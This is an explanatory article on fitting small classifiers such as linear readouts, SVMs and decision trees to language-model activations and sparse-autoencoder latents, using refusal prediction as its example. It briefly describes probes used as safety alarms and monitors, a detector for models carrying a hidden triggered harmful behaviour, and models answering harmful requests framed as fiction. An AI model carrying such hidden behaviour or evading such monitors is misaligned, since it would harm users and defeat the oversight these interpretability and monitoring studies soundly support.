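# Decision trees, support vector machines and other small classifiers as readouts of a model's internal features

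## What a readout is and why it is kept small

A readout is a small classifier, such as a linear model or a short decision tree, that takes numbers from inside a neural network and predicts something from them. Researchers train the readout on examples while the network stays frozen. Most of the literature calls these classifiers probes. Some people build them as alarms, for instance to flag when a chatbot is about to help with something dangerous. Others examine the fitted classifier to see which internal quantities it relies on and learn from that how the network works. A classifier used this way has to meet a much higher standard than an alarm, which only has to be right often enough.

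Refusal is a useful example. Given a user's request, a language model either answers or replies that it cannot help. We can ask which internal features predict a refusal before the model generates the first word of its reply.

### Activations and internal features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token from the previous layer's lists. The numbers are called activations, and each list is an activation vector. In the usual design, a token's vector can draw on all the tokens before it, so the vector at the last token of the prompt can carry information about the whole request. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, records the activations at that token in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers. Each question yields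 29 vectors, one for the input and one for each layer. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, for a total of about 59,000 per question.

It would be convenient if each number had one meaning. Mostly it does not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe single neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore look for other units. One is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of all the numbers in a vector. Another comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active units out of thousands:

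activation ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each v is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, and each a is the strength of one unit, or latent, on the current token. Training pushes the sum to match the original vector while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with 32 times as many latents as the vector has entries for one model, and eight times as many for another.

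A language model usually labels a latent by summarising the texts on which the latent is most active. Yeo and colleagues warn that such explanations can be unfaithful, so a label like "refusal" is best treated as a guess. Other researchers select latents by their activity instead. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies latent 10661 at layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B by searching for latents that fire often and strongly while the model declines to explain how to hack into a computer.

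For a readout, an internal feature is any single measurable quantity taken from the activations, such as a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on related behaviour. A readout only needs its features to help predict the label. It is trained on a table with one row per request, one column per internal feature and a last column for the label.

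### Decoding a fact, predicting a behaviour

The last column can record a fact about the input, such as whether the request is harmful, or a behaviour label, meaning what the network did, such as whether it refused. The activations and the classifier may be identical in both cases. Since models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the two sets of labels are also nearly the same, so it is easy to train a classifier on one and describe the results as if they were about the other.

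Some models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the earlier token, requests cluster by whether they are harmful. At the later one, they cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse, so a harmful request that the model will answer is grouped with the harmless ones. It is unclear how general this is. *HARC* (2026) finds the same kind of structure in five model families, but the angle between the harm direction and the refusal direction changes from layer to layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depended on harm specifically in two of the four models it examined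 and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth was indeterminate.

The choice of examples can hide the difference between a latent that tracks harm and one that tracks refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks SAE latents by how much more often they fire on harmful requests that the model refused than on benign requests that it answered. This comparison intentionally leaves out cases where the model misbehaves, so "harmful" and "refused" are the same label in the remaining examples, and a latent that tracks harm can score as high as one that tracks refusal. Only harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused can separate the two.

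A model alone determines whether it refuses a question, but the correctness of its answer also depends on the world. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and counted 235 correct answers, 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. A readout of the model's activations separated refusals from wrong answers 7.4 percentage points better than the best classifier that saw only the question. The gain in separating correct from incorrect answers was about three points or less, within the noise. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) likewise found that readouts could often predict abstentions but failed to predict wrong answers. The pattern does not always hold. On Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's readouts beat the question-only classifiers on correctness by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

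Behaviour labels are practical because nobody needs to know the truth to assign them, but they still contain errors. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B itself sort the replies into correct, refusal and wrong, then compared its labels with those of a stronger model that could search the web. Agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Write f(x) for the network's decision on input x, y(x) for the true label, and g(x) for the output of the readout. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which g(x) = y(x). Fidelity is the share on which g(x) = f(x). Suppose a model receives 100 requests, half of them harmful, and two readouts each learn their own label perfectly (the numbers are invented):

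| Requests | Number | Network | Readout trained on harm | Readout trained on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | refuses | harmful | refuses |
| Harmful | 10 | answers | harmful | answers |
| Harmless | 5 | refuses | harmless | refuses |
| Harmless | 45 | answers | harmless | answers |

If "harmful" and "refuses" count as the same output, the readout trained on harm has 100% accuracy and 85% fidelity, while the readout trained on refusal has 85% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Researchers use these terms loosely. When the labels record the model's behaviour, a probe's reported "accuracy" is fidelity, which Ashok and May call consistency.

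Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, fitted decision trees to imitate small neural networks and reported both how often each tree was right and how often it agreed with its network. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time. The tree was right 81.8% of the time and agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right slightly more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%).

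High fidelity is weak evidence that a classifier reflects a network's internal workings when the network is accurate. If a network is right 95% of the time, a classifier that always gives the correct answer has a fidelity of 95%, even if it uses no information about the network. The inputs the network gets wrong provide a better test, because on a yes-or-no task that classifier would agree with the network on none of them. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to short rules fitted to the internal features of language models that researchers would normally use to classify text, for example as spam or toxic. On 281 inputs where the model contradicted the dataset's label, the rules matched the model's output 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for rules built on the words of the text. The internal features therefore carry some information about the model's own errors,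 though the rules miss about a third of them.

### Reasons to keep the classifier small

The simplest reason to keep a readout small is that a person has to read it. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes. Gao and colleagues found that, on average over six yes-or-no tasks, one internal variable reproduced 76.7% of a model's decisions and 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. A person can read 16 signed weights in a few minutes.

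Small classifiers also need little data. Ashok and May report that fewer than a thousand examples were often enough. Running the classifiers takes little computation too. A linear readout on one of Kazei's vectors takes 2,048 multiplications, while the model performs well over a billion for each token it processes. When Ashok and May's readout predicted with high confidence the answer a model would reach after writing out its reasoning, they skipped the reasoning. This reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average over 27 datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

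The last reason to keep a readout small is that a powerful classifier's high score may not reflect what the network computes. Activations can preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful classifier with enough data could recover the request from them and learn to classify it as harmful or not, even if the network had never computed anything of the kind. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether the representation encodes the structure being probed for or the probe has just learned the task.

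Pimentel and colleagues, cited in Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2022), argue for using the most complex probe available, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the activations contain. That argument is sound if the aim is to measure the total information. A simple classifier seems better for finding information that a later layer could use with little further work.

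### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe receives the activation vector of a word and must output one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. For the control task they draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and keep it fixed. If "river" draws the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag in every sentence. No grammar can help with such labels. The only way to get them right is to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They then train the same kind of probe on both tasks and define

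selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They ran the test on ELMo, a language model of the time. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Smaller training sets also raised selectivity on this task, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary facts. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise it.

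Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so using a linear readout does not rule out memorisation. Simple probes are also less accurate on harder tasks. When the task was to find the word on which another word grammatically depends, the simple probe reached 89.0% and the probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3%, although the hidden-layer probe scored higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one.

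*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what the control measures. It points out that control accuracy reflects the probe alone only if the representations contain nothing that helps predict the random labels. But they contain the word's identity, which does help. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags and would count as the least selective of those compared, though the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is probably best read as a warning that the probe could have memorised the labels, since it does not prove that the probe did.

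Controls are harder to design for refusal, a difficulty Belinkov raises for sentence-level properties in general. A probe can memorise words because they recur, but a whole request typically occurs once. The control has to target whatever shortcut is plausible in the data at hand. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For refusal, the obvious shortcut is the topic, so one matching control would give each topic a single random label, and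 the other would shuffle the refusal labels among requests on the same topic.

### Rule extraction and probing

These readouts combine two lines of research, rule extraction and probing. Rule extraction, already an active field in the early 1990s, tried to replace a trained network with something a person could follow. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, generates new inputs, labels them with the network, and grows a decision tree from the results, at each step expanding the branch where more detail would most increase the tree's fidelity to the network. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and its trees split on input features such as a patient's test results. Probing trains classifiers on a model's internal representations. Belinkov dates the first such studies to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic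 properties from word vectors. Others soon applied the idea to the hidden layers of translation systems and image classifiers. These researchers mostly predicted properties of the input, and cared more about the classifier's score at each layer than about its form. A readout of refusal predicts the network's own decision, as in rule extraction, from its internal features, as in probing.

A fitted classifier can predict a network's behaviour well without describing how the network produces it. If a tree predicts refusal well and splits first on latent 10661, nothing in the training procedure ensures that the network also uses that latent first. Belinkov notes that the network and the probe are trained separately, and Barez and colleagues add that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for models with a hidden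 harmful behaviour from a few pairs of generic questions and answers, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous. It ranked a triggered input above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Their explanation was that the two kinds of input lie so far apart in the activations that many directions would separate them. The detector is an excellent alarm, but the particular direction it uses may reveal little about the mechanism, the steps inside the network that cause the output.

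## From activations to a table of features

Researchers building the table for a readout must choose which layer and tokens to read, whether to use raw activations or SAE latents, how to combine values across tokens, and which columns to keep. Each choice limits what researchers can learn from the fitted classifier. For example, a decision tree cannot use a latent that was left out of the table, however much the network relies on it.

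### Layer and token position

Most people choose a layer by fitting a simple readout at several depths and keeping the depth where it scores best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer open model from Google, this way. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tried an early, a middle and a late layer in three models of the same family and found that the middle layers worked slightly better. Researchers could pick a layer that favours their preferred method. To avoid this, Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, a comparison of 19 ways of combining tokens, chose the layer where plain averaging worked best on the training data. The methods ranked almost the same at the other layers.

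A high score shows that the label is easy to predict from the features at that layer. The network may have computed the decision to refuse several layers earlier. In that case, the classifier detects the result of the decision, and the features that led to it may already have weakened.

The choice of token matters even more. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* selected its refusal latents by their activity on the tokens of a written refusal. These latents may be inactive at the end of the prompt, where a readout has to predict whether the model will refuse. If the table includes tokens from the reply, the readout can detect the refusal instead of predicting it, so the rows should stop just before the reply begins. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) follows the same rule for models that label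 sentences, reading only the token just before the label.

Finding the last token takes care because programs that process prompts in batches pad the short ones, and GPT-2 uses the same symbol for padding as for the start and end of a text. The code for *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses one shared function to find the last real token at every stage. The first token is useless to a readout because it is a start marker, the same for every text. Agarwal's readouts had an AUC there (the probability that a readout scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.50, which is chance.

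### Pooling over tokens

Prompts differ in length, but every row of the table needs the same columns. One solution is to read only the last token. Another is pooling, which combines the values at all tokens into one value per column. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the usual argument for pooling. Although each vector contains context from earlier tokens, that context is compressed, so pooling can recover information that no single position keeps.

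Take the prompt "Pick this lock", count it as three tokens, and suppose the SAE has only four latents (the numbers are invented). The network processes the prompt once, and the SAE converts each token's activation vector into four strengths. Each pooling rule then produces a different row:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick" | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| "this" | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
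| "lock" | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Last token** | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Mean** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Maximum** | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| **Sum** | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| **Sum, then 1 if above 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the model refuses and we read the last token, the finished row is 2.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3, "refused".

Latent C is missing from the last-token row and has the largest value in the maximum row. A tree built on last tokens can't detect C in this prompt, although the network may have used it two tokens earlier. If the tree is built on maxima instead, a split on C only shows that the latent fired somewhere in the prompt. The maximum row also combines values from different tokens. A and C were never active at the same token, so a branch that requires both need not match any vector the network computed.

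Maximum pooling also gives a prompt many more active features than a single token has. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) trains an SAE on a news classifier, with exactly 8 of 6,144 latents active at each token. It counts a latent as active on an article if any token activates it, so a 50-token article can have up to 400 active latents. With that many candidates, one is more likely to match the label by chance. Longer prompts also have more active latents and larger sums, so if refused requests tend to be longer, the readout can partly predict refusal from length. For this reason, Agarwal lets a passage and its rewritten version differ by at most 25 tokens. Averaging removes most of the effect of length but dilutes brief signals. For example, a latent with a strength of 2.4 on one token out of 300 and zero on the rest has a mean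 of 0.008.

No single pooling rule is best in every case. Across 17 concepts and three models, Agarwal's readouts of raw activations had an average AUC of 0.770 with the mean, 0.764 with the last token and 0.748 with the maximum. The best of the 19 rules reached 0.780. The gaps were larger on moderately difficult concepts, where the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. For SAE latents, *AbsTopK* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) detected environmental content best with the last token, and social and governance content best with the maximum.

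It seems more important to use the same rule in fitting and testing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and scored texts by the maximum over all tokens. This was worse than scoring at the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUC for truthfulness. Scoring by the maximum might still work for directions fitted to all tokens, which the paper did not try.

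### Binarising

Gallifant and colleagues sum each latent's activations over the tokens, then replace the sum with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This saves memory and filters out weak activations. It also makes a readout easier to explain, since every column records whether a latent was on.

Binarising discards how strongly each latent was active. If a network refuses only when some latent is very active, a tree fitted to binarised columns cannot find the level at which that happens, because the researcher has already set the threshold. Small differences in the threshold can also change which latents count as on. Gallifant and colleagues' equation uses a threshold of 1, but they later describe a feature as on when it is above zero, so latent D, with a sum of 0.9, is off under the first definition and on under the second. Summing over tokens also lets weak activations pass the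 threshold. Latent B never exceeds 0.6 at any token, but its sum passes 1, and in a long enough prompt any latent with a faint, steady activation will pass.

The evidence that binarising improves accuracy is mixed. Gallifant and colleagues found that binarising all the latents performed as well as the best version that kept only the strongest latents at each token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested binarising separately and found no significant benefit.

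### Choosing columns in advance

An SAE may have anywhere from sixteen thousand to a million latents, and a table of refusals may have a few hundred rows. Researchers therefore often discard most of the columns before fitting anything. Kantamneni and colleagues score each latent by

and keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference, ignoring its sign.

This rule favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 50 in one group and 48 in the other scores 2, even if its values in the two groups overlap heavily. It therefore beats a latent that is always 1 in one group and always 0 in the other, which scores only 1. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this and note that correcting for scale helped in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments when fewer than 32 latents remained. The problem matters little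 to them because they keep 1,024 latents, but it matters a great deal for a readout small enough to read. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids it by ignoring how strongly a latent fires and scoring how much information whether it fires gives about the label.

A more serious limitation is that the two sets of prompts determine which features the readout can use. Suppose we keep the latents that differ most between harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered. Suppose the model also answers harmful requests framed as fiction, and one latent tracks this framing. Neither set contains such prompts, so the latent is inactive in both, scores zero and is left out of the table. The readout may then predict refusal perfectly on these two sets without the feature that explains the exceptions. The same rule discards latents that matter only in combination.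 A latent can have the same average in both groups and still be informative once we know the value of another latent. Trees are good at finding such combinations, but they can't if one of the latents has been left out of the table.

Selection can also leak information from the test data. With 16,000 columns and 200 rows, some latents will match the labels by chance, and if the selection used the test rows, these latents will appear to work on those rows too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by repeating the selection within every training fold. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports a milder leak, in which one readout used the validation data to drop some latents according to how often they fired. This step used no labels, but the paper still describes the resulting accuracy as slightly optimistic.

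Keeping every column avoids these problems but makes the classifier hard to read. On toxic text, Gallifant and colleagues' classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 using all the binarised latents, and 0.75 to 0.80 using only a few dozen latents chosen by mean difference. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. In a separate comparison that included training on one language and testing on another, the small sets scored higher on average and varied less.

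### Attaching the label and splitting the rows

Le Bail and colleagues use the model's predicted class as the behaviour label. Kerrigan and colleagues keep both the predicted and the true class, so they can list the latents most associated with a particular mistake, such as classifying a science story as business news.

Tyagi and Heimersheim want their readouts to detect what a model believes, so for spam detection they keep only the emails that the model classifies correctly. Each label then matches both the email's true class and the model's classification. But this filtering also removes the model's errors, which are the best test of fidelity.

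Gallifant and colleagues also predicted whether Gemma-2-9B-IT, the instruction-tuned 9B model, would answer factual questions correctly. Another model graded the answers, and the columns came from latents active on the question and any accompanying passage. With the correct passage, F1 was above 0.80. Latents from the much smaller 2B model predicted the 9B model's correctness nearly as well as the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. Gallifant and colleagues see this as promising for using small models to monitor large ones. It also suggests that an accurate readout may not explain how the 9B model reaches its answers. The 2B model's latents play no part in the 9B model's computation, so both readouts may be picking up which questions are hard.

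The last step is to divide the rows into training and test sets. Agarwal removed 87 passages that appeared word for word in both. Exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and prompts made from the same template. If "Pick this lock" is in the training set and "How do I pick this lock?" is in the test set, and the model refuses both, a readout can score well on the test set by learning that questions about locks get refused. A grouped split avoids this by giving all variants of an example the same group number and assigning each whole group to either the training set or the test set.

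Random splits can also make a readout look worse than it is. For several concepts, Agarwal creates the negative example by rewriting the positive one without the words that carry the concept. If a pair is split between the training and test sets, a readout that has learned to predict the label from the topic will get the test example wrong. Grouping related prompts in the same split prevents both errors. It also makes the features easier to interpret, because a latent that only identifies one family of prompts no longer raises the test score.

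### Raw activations or SAE latents

Gallifant and colleagues conclude that SAE latents make better columns than raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that they offer no consistent advantage. Their designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 9B-IT | Gemma-2-9B, with core results repeated on Llama-3.1-8B |
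| Tasks | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxicity in several languages | 113 yes-or-no datasets |
| SAE columns | All latents (about 16,000 to 131,000) | Usually 16 or 128, chosen by mean difference |
| Tokens used for SAE columns | All, summed and binarised | Last only; maximum over all in a follow-up |
| Raw-activation baseline | Linear readout of the last token | Five kinds of classifier on the last token; weighted pooling in the follow-up |

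Gallifant and colleagues' classifiers on SAE latents often beat both the raw-activation baseline and a classifier that used only word counts. On toxic text, the raw-activation baseline reached an F1 of 0.80 to 0.85, about five points below the classifiers on SAE latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE readouts to a set of good existing methods would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE readouts among the options and once without. SAE readouts had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. They also did not help on average when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong, the conditions where the researchers had expected them to be useful.

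The most revealing experiment is the follow-up on 60 of the datasets. When all readouts used only the last token, SAEs won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE readouts could take the maximum over all tokens while the baselines still used only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baselines access to all tokens as well, with a readout of the form

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ is proportional to exp(xₜ · q).

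Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. Training fits the vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and the vector v, which is used to predict the label. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing many tokens with one, and Gallifant and colleagues' main comparison has the same imbalance. Even when the baseline gets all the tokens, the comparison is unfair if the pooling rule suits only latents. Kantamneni and colleagues make this criticism of a 2024 study from Anthropic, which took the maximum over tokens for raw activations too. The maximum of a latent shows whether something occurred anywhere in the text, but the maximum of a single entry of a raw vector usually has no such meaning.

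The unequal baseline is probably the main reason the conclusions differ, but nobody has shown that it is the only one. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that both groups tested pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain the disagreement. They call for a study that varies the pooling, feature selection and classifier while holding the model, layer, data split and tuning effort fixed.

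Other work from 2026 mostly supports Kantamneni and colleagues, so raw activations are the better default if prediction is all that matters. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older SAEs on one standard benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations made from known features. Linear readouts of the raw activations detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

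### What the names are worth

SAE latents are still worth using because they come with labels. A reader can't tell what entry 1,417 of an activation vector means, but a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" seems easy to understand. The drawbacks are that some of the labels are wrong and that the SAE leaves out part of the activation.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the single best latent for many of their datasets. The one that best identified places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The living-room latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French test prompts, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A more accurate name would have mentioned English. In other cases the name was plausible but had nothing to do with the task. A latent for strings of numbers distinguished Obama-era headlines from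 others with an AUC of 0.782, and one that fired mainly on full stops helped to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, a cue specific to that dataset.

Latents can also correctly classify mislabelled examples. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent repeatedly fired on faulty sentences that were labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the dataset's labels, and on those sentences the latent matched the vote considerably more often than a readout of the raw activations did. An SAE learns its latents without the labels, so it cannot learn the labels' mistakes. The raw activations were still enough to uncover the problem, since most of the sentences that their readout marked as faulty but the dataset labelled grammatical were faulty.

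A sensible name and a good score, even together, are weak evidence that a latent is a real unit of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. A language model using the latents' labels to predict which texts would activate them scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When the directions were fixed at random values, the best single latent classified texts with 0.70 accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. The researchers' explanation is that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance.

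A table of SAE features leaves out part of the activation. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, a fully trained SAE with about 160 active latents per token accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations of a 2B model. The table has no column for the other 15%, which may or may not matter for refusal. A concept can also be present when its latent is off. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. A weapons latent might be inactive on a request about grenades because a grenade latent is active instead, and a tree would send that request down the "no weapons" branch.

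A simple check is to fit a second readout to the raw activations at the same layer and tokens, with the same labels and split. If it predicts refusals much better than the readout of named latents, the named latents leave out information that helps predict refusals.

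## Linear readouts and support vector machines

The simplest readout to fit to the table is a linear one. It multiplies each column by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x is one row of the table, w holds one weight per internal feature, and b is the intercept. A positive score predicts a refusal and a negative score predicts an answer. The points that score exactly zero form the boundary between the classes, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in higher dimensions, when there are more. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary.

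If one line separates the refused requests from the answered ones, many other lines usually do too, and they give the features different weights. A fitting method therefore needs a rule for choosing one line.

### Logistic regression and the margin

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability of refusal, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Let y be +1 for a refused request and −1 for an answered one. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

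log(1 + e^(−y × score)).

This loss is large when the score has the wrong sign. It shrinks as the score grows in the right direction but never reaches zero, so even the most clear-cut request still affects the weights.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss instead:

max(0, 1 − y × score).

The hinge loss is zero for any request that scores at least 1 on its own side. Suppose a table has two features and four requests (the numbers are invented), and the fitted readout has w = (1, 0) and b = −2:

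| Features | Network | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | refuses | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | refuses | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | answers | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | answers | −2 | 0 |

Moving one unit in the direction of w changes the score by ‖w‖, the length of w, so the strip between the scores −1 and +1 is 2/‖w‖ wide. This width is called the margin. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, choose the boundary with the widest margin. Here ‖w‖ is 1 and the margin is 2. No line can have a wider margin, because the points (3, 1) and (1, 1) are only 2 apart.

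Most real tables contain requests on the wrong side of any line. Cortes and Vapnik's answer was a soft margin, which tolerates some violations at a price. In its usual modern form, the SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses).

Lowering C reduces the penalty for violations, which favours a wider margin. With C = 1, the solution in the example stays the same. With C = 0.1, the weights become (0.37, −0.07), b becomes −0.86 and the margin widens to 5.3. Every request is still on the correct side, but the second feature now counts slightly against refusal. Logistic regression software often has a C that plays the same role. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) chooses it by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data, scoring the rest, and repeating with different parts held out.

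### Weights name features, support vectors name examples

The SVM's weights can also be written as a sum over training examples:

w = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + …

Each multiplier α is zero or positive, and the examples with positive multipliers are the support vectors. In the example above they are (3, 1) and (1, 1), each with a multiplier of ½, which gives the weights ½(3, 1) − ½(1, 1) = (1, 0). Deleting (5, 0) or (0, 2) changes nothing. Deleting (3, 1) changes the weights to about (0.47, −0.12), so whether the second feature has any weight depends on a single request.

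A researcher can therefore inspect both the weights and the support vectors of an SVM. The weights show which features the readout uses, though their size is not a straightforward measure of importance. The support vectors are the requests that determine the boundary. With a soft margin, these are the requests on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. They are worth rereading because they include the requests that are hardest for the readout to classify and any that are on the wrong side because they were mislabeled.

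A kernel SVM keeps the support vectors but loses the weights. It replaces the products between examples with another measure of similarity, K, so that the boundary can curve:

score = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + α₂y₂K(x₂, x) + … + b

One common choice of the kernel K is close to 1 for two nearly identical rows and falls towards zero as they move apart. The readout then scores a new request by comparing it with stored requests, so no term in the formula belongs to a single feature. The kernel SVM is still linear, but in a much larger set of features built from the original ones. For a quadratic kernel on 75 features, there are 2,925 of these, most of them products of two features. Cortes and Vapnik mention a billion for polynomials of degree 4 or 5 on 200 features, and for some kernels the number is infinite. A kernel SVM can still show which past requests a new one resembles, but it is a poor choice for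 finding which latents predict refusal.

The list of support vectors is useful only if it is short. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, prove that with enough features relative to the number of examples, every training example becomes a support vector. For independent Gaussian noise features, later work that they cite puts this transition at around 2n log n features for n examples. For 200 requests that is about 2,100 features, close to the length of one activation vector in Qwen3-1.7B. Real activations are correlated, so the transition would need a longer vector. When examples far outnumber features, the same kind of idealised calculation gives roughly as many support vectors as features. A readout of 16 latents fitted to 1,600 separable requests would have about 15 support vectors.

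The number of support vectors also matters for accuracy. If the data are separable, deleting an example that is not a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so a readout trained without that example would still classify it correctly. Cortes and Vapnik use this to show that the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected share of training examples that are support vectors. In one of their experiments, the share was as low as 3%. When every example is a support vector, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative, although Hsu and colleagues note that such an SVM can still predict well.

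### Spreading and concentrating the weight

The ½‖w‖² in the SVM is an example of an L2 penalty, which charges for the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty charges for the sum of their absolute values. Suppose two latents always have the same strength and the readout needs a total weight of 2 between them:

| Weights | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
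| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 |

When latents are near-duplicates, an L2 penalty spreads the weight evenly among them. An L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided, so a tiny advantage for one latent is enough to give it all the weight. L1 readouts therefore use fewer latents, but a weight of zero is weak evidence that a latent is uninformative, because the latent may duplicate one that the readout kept.

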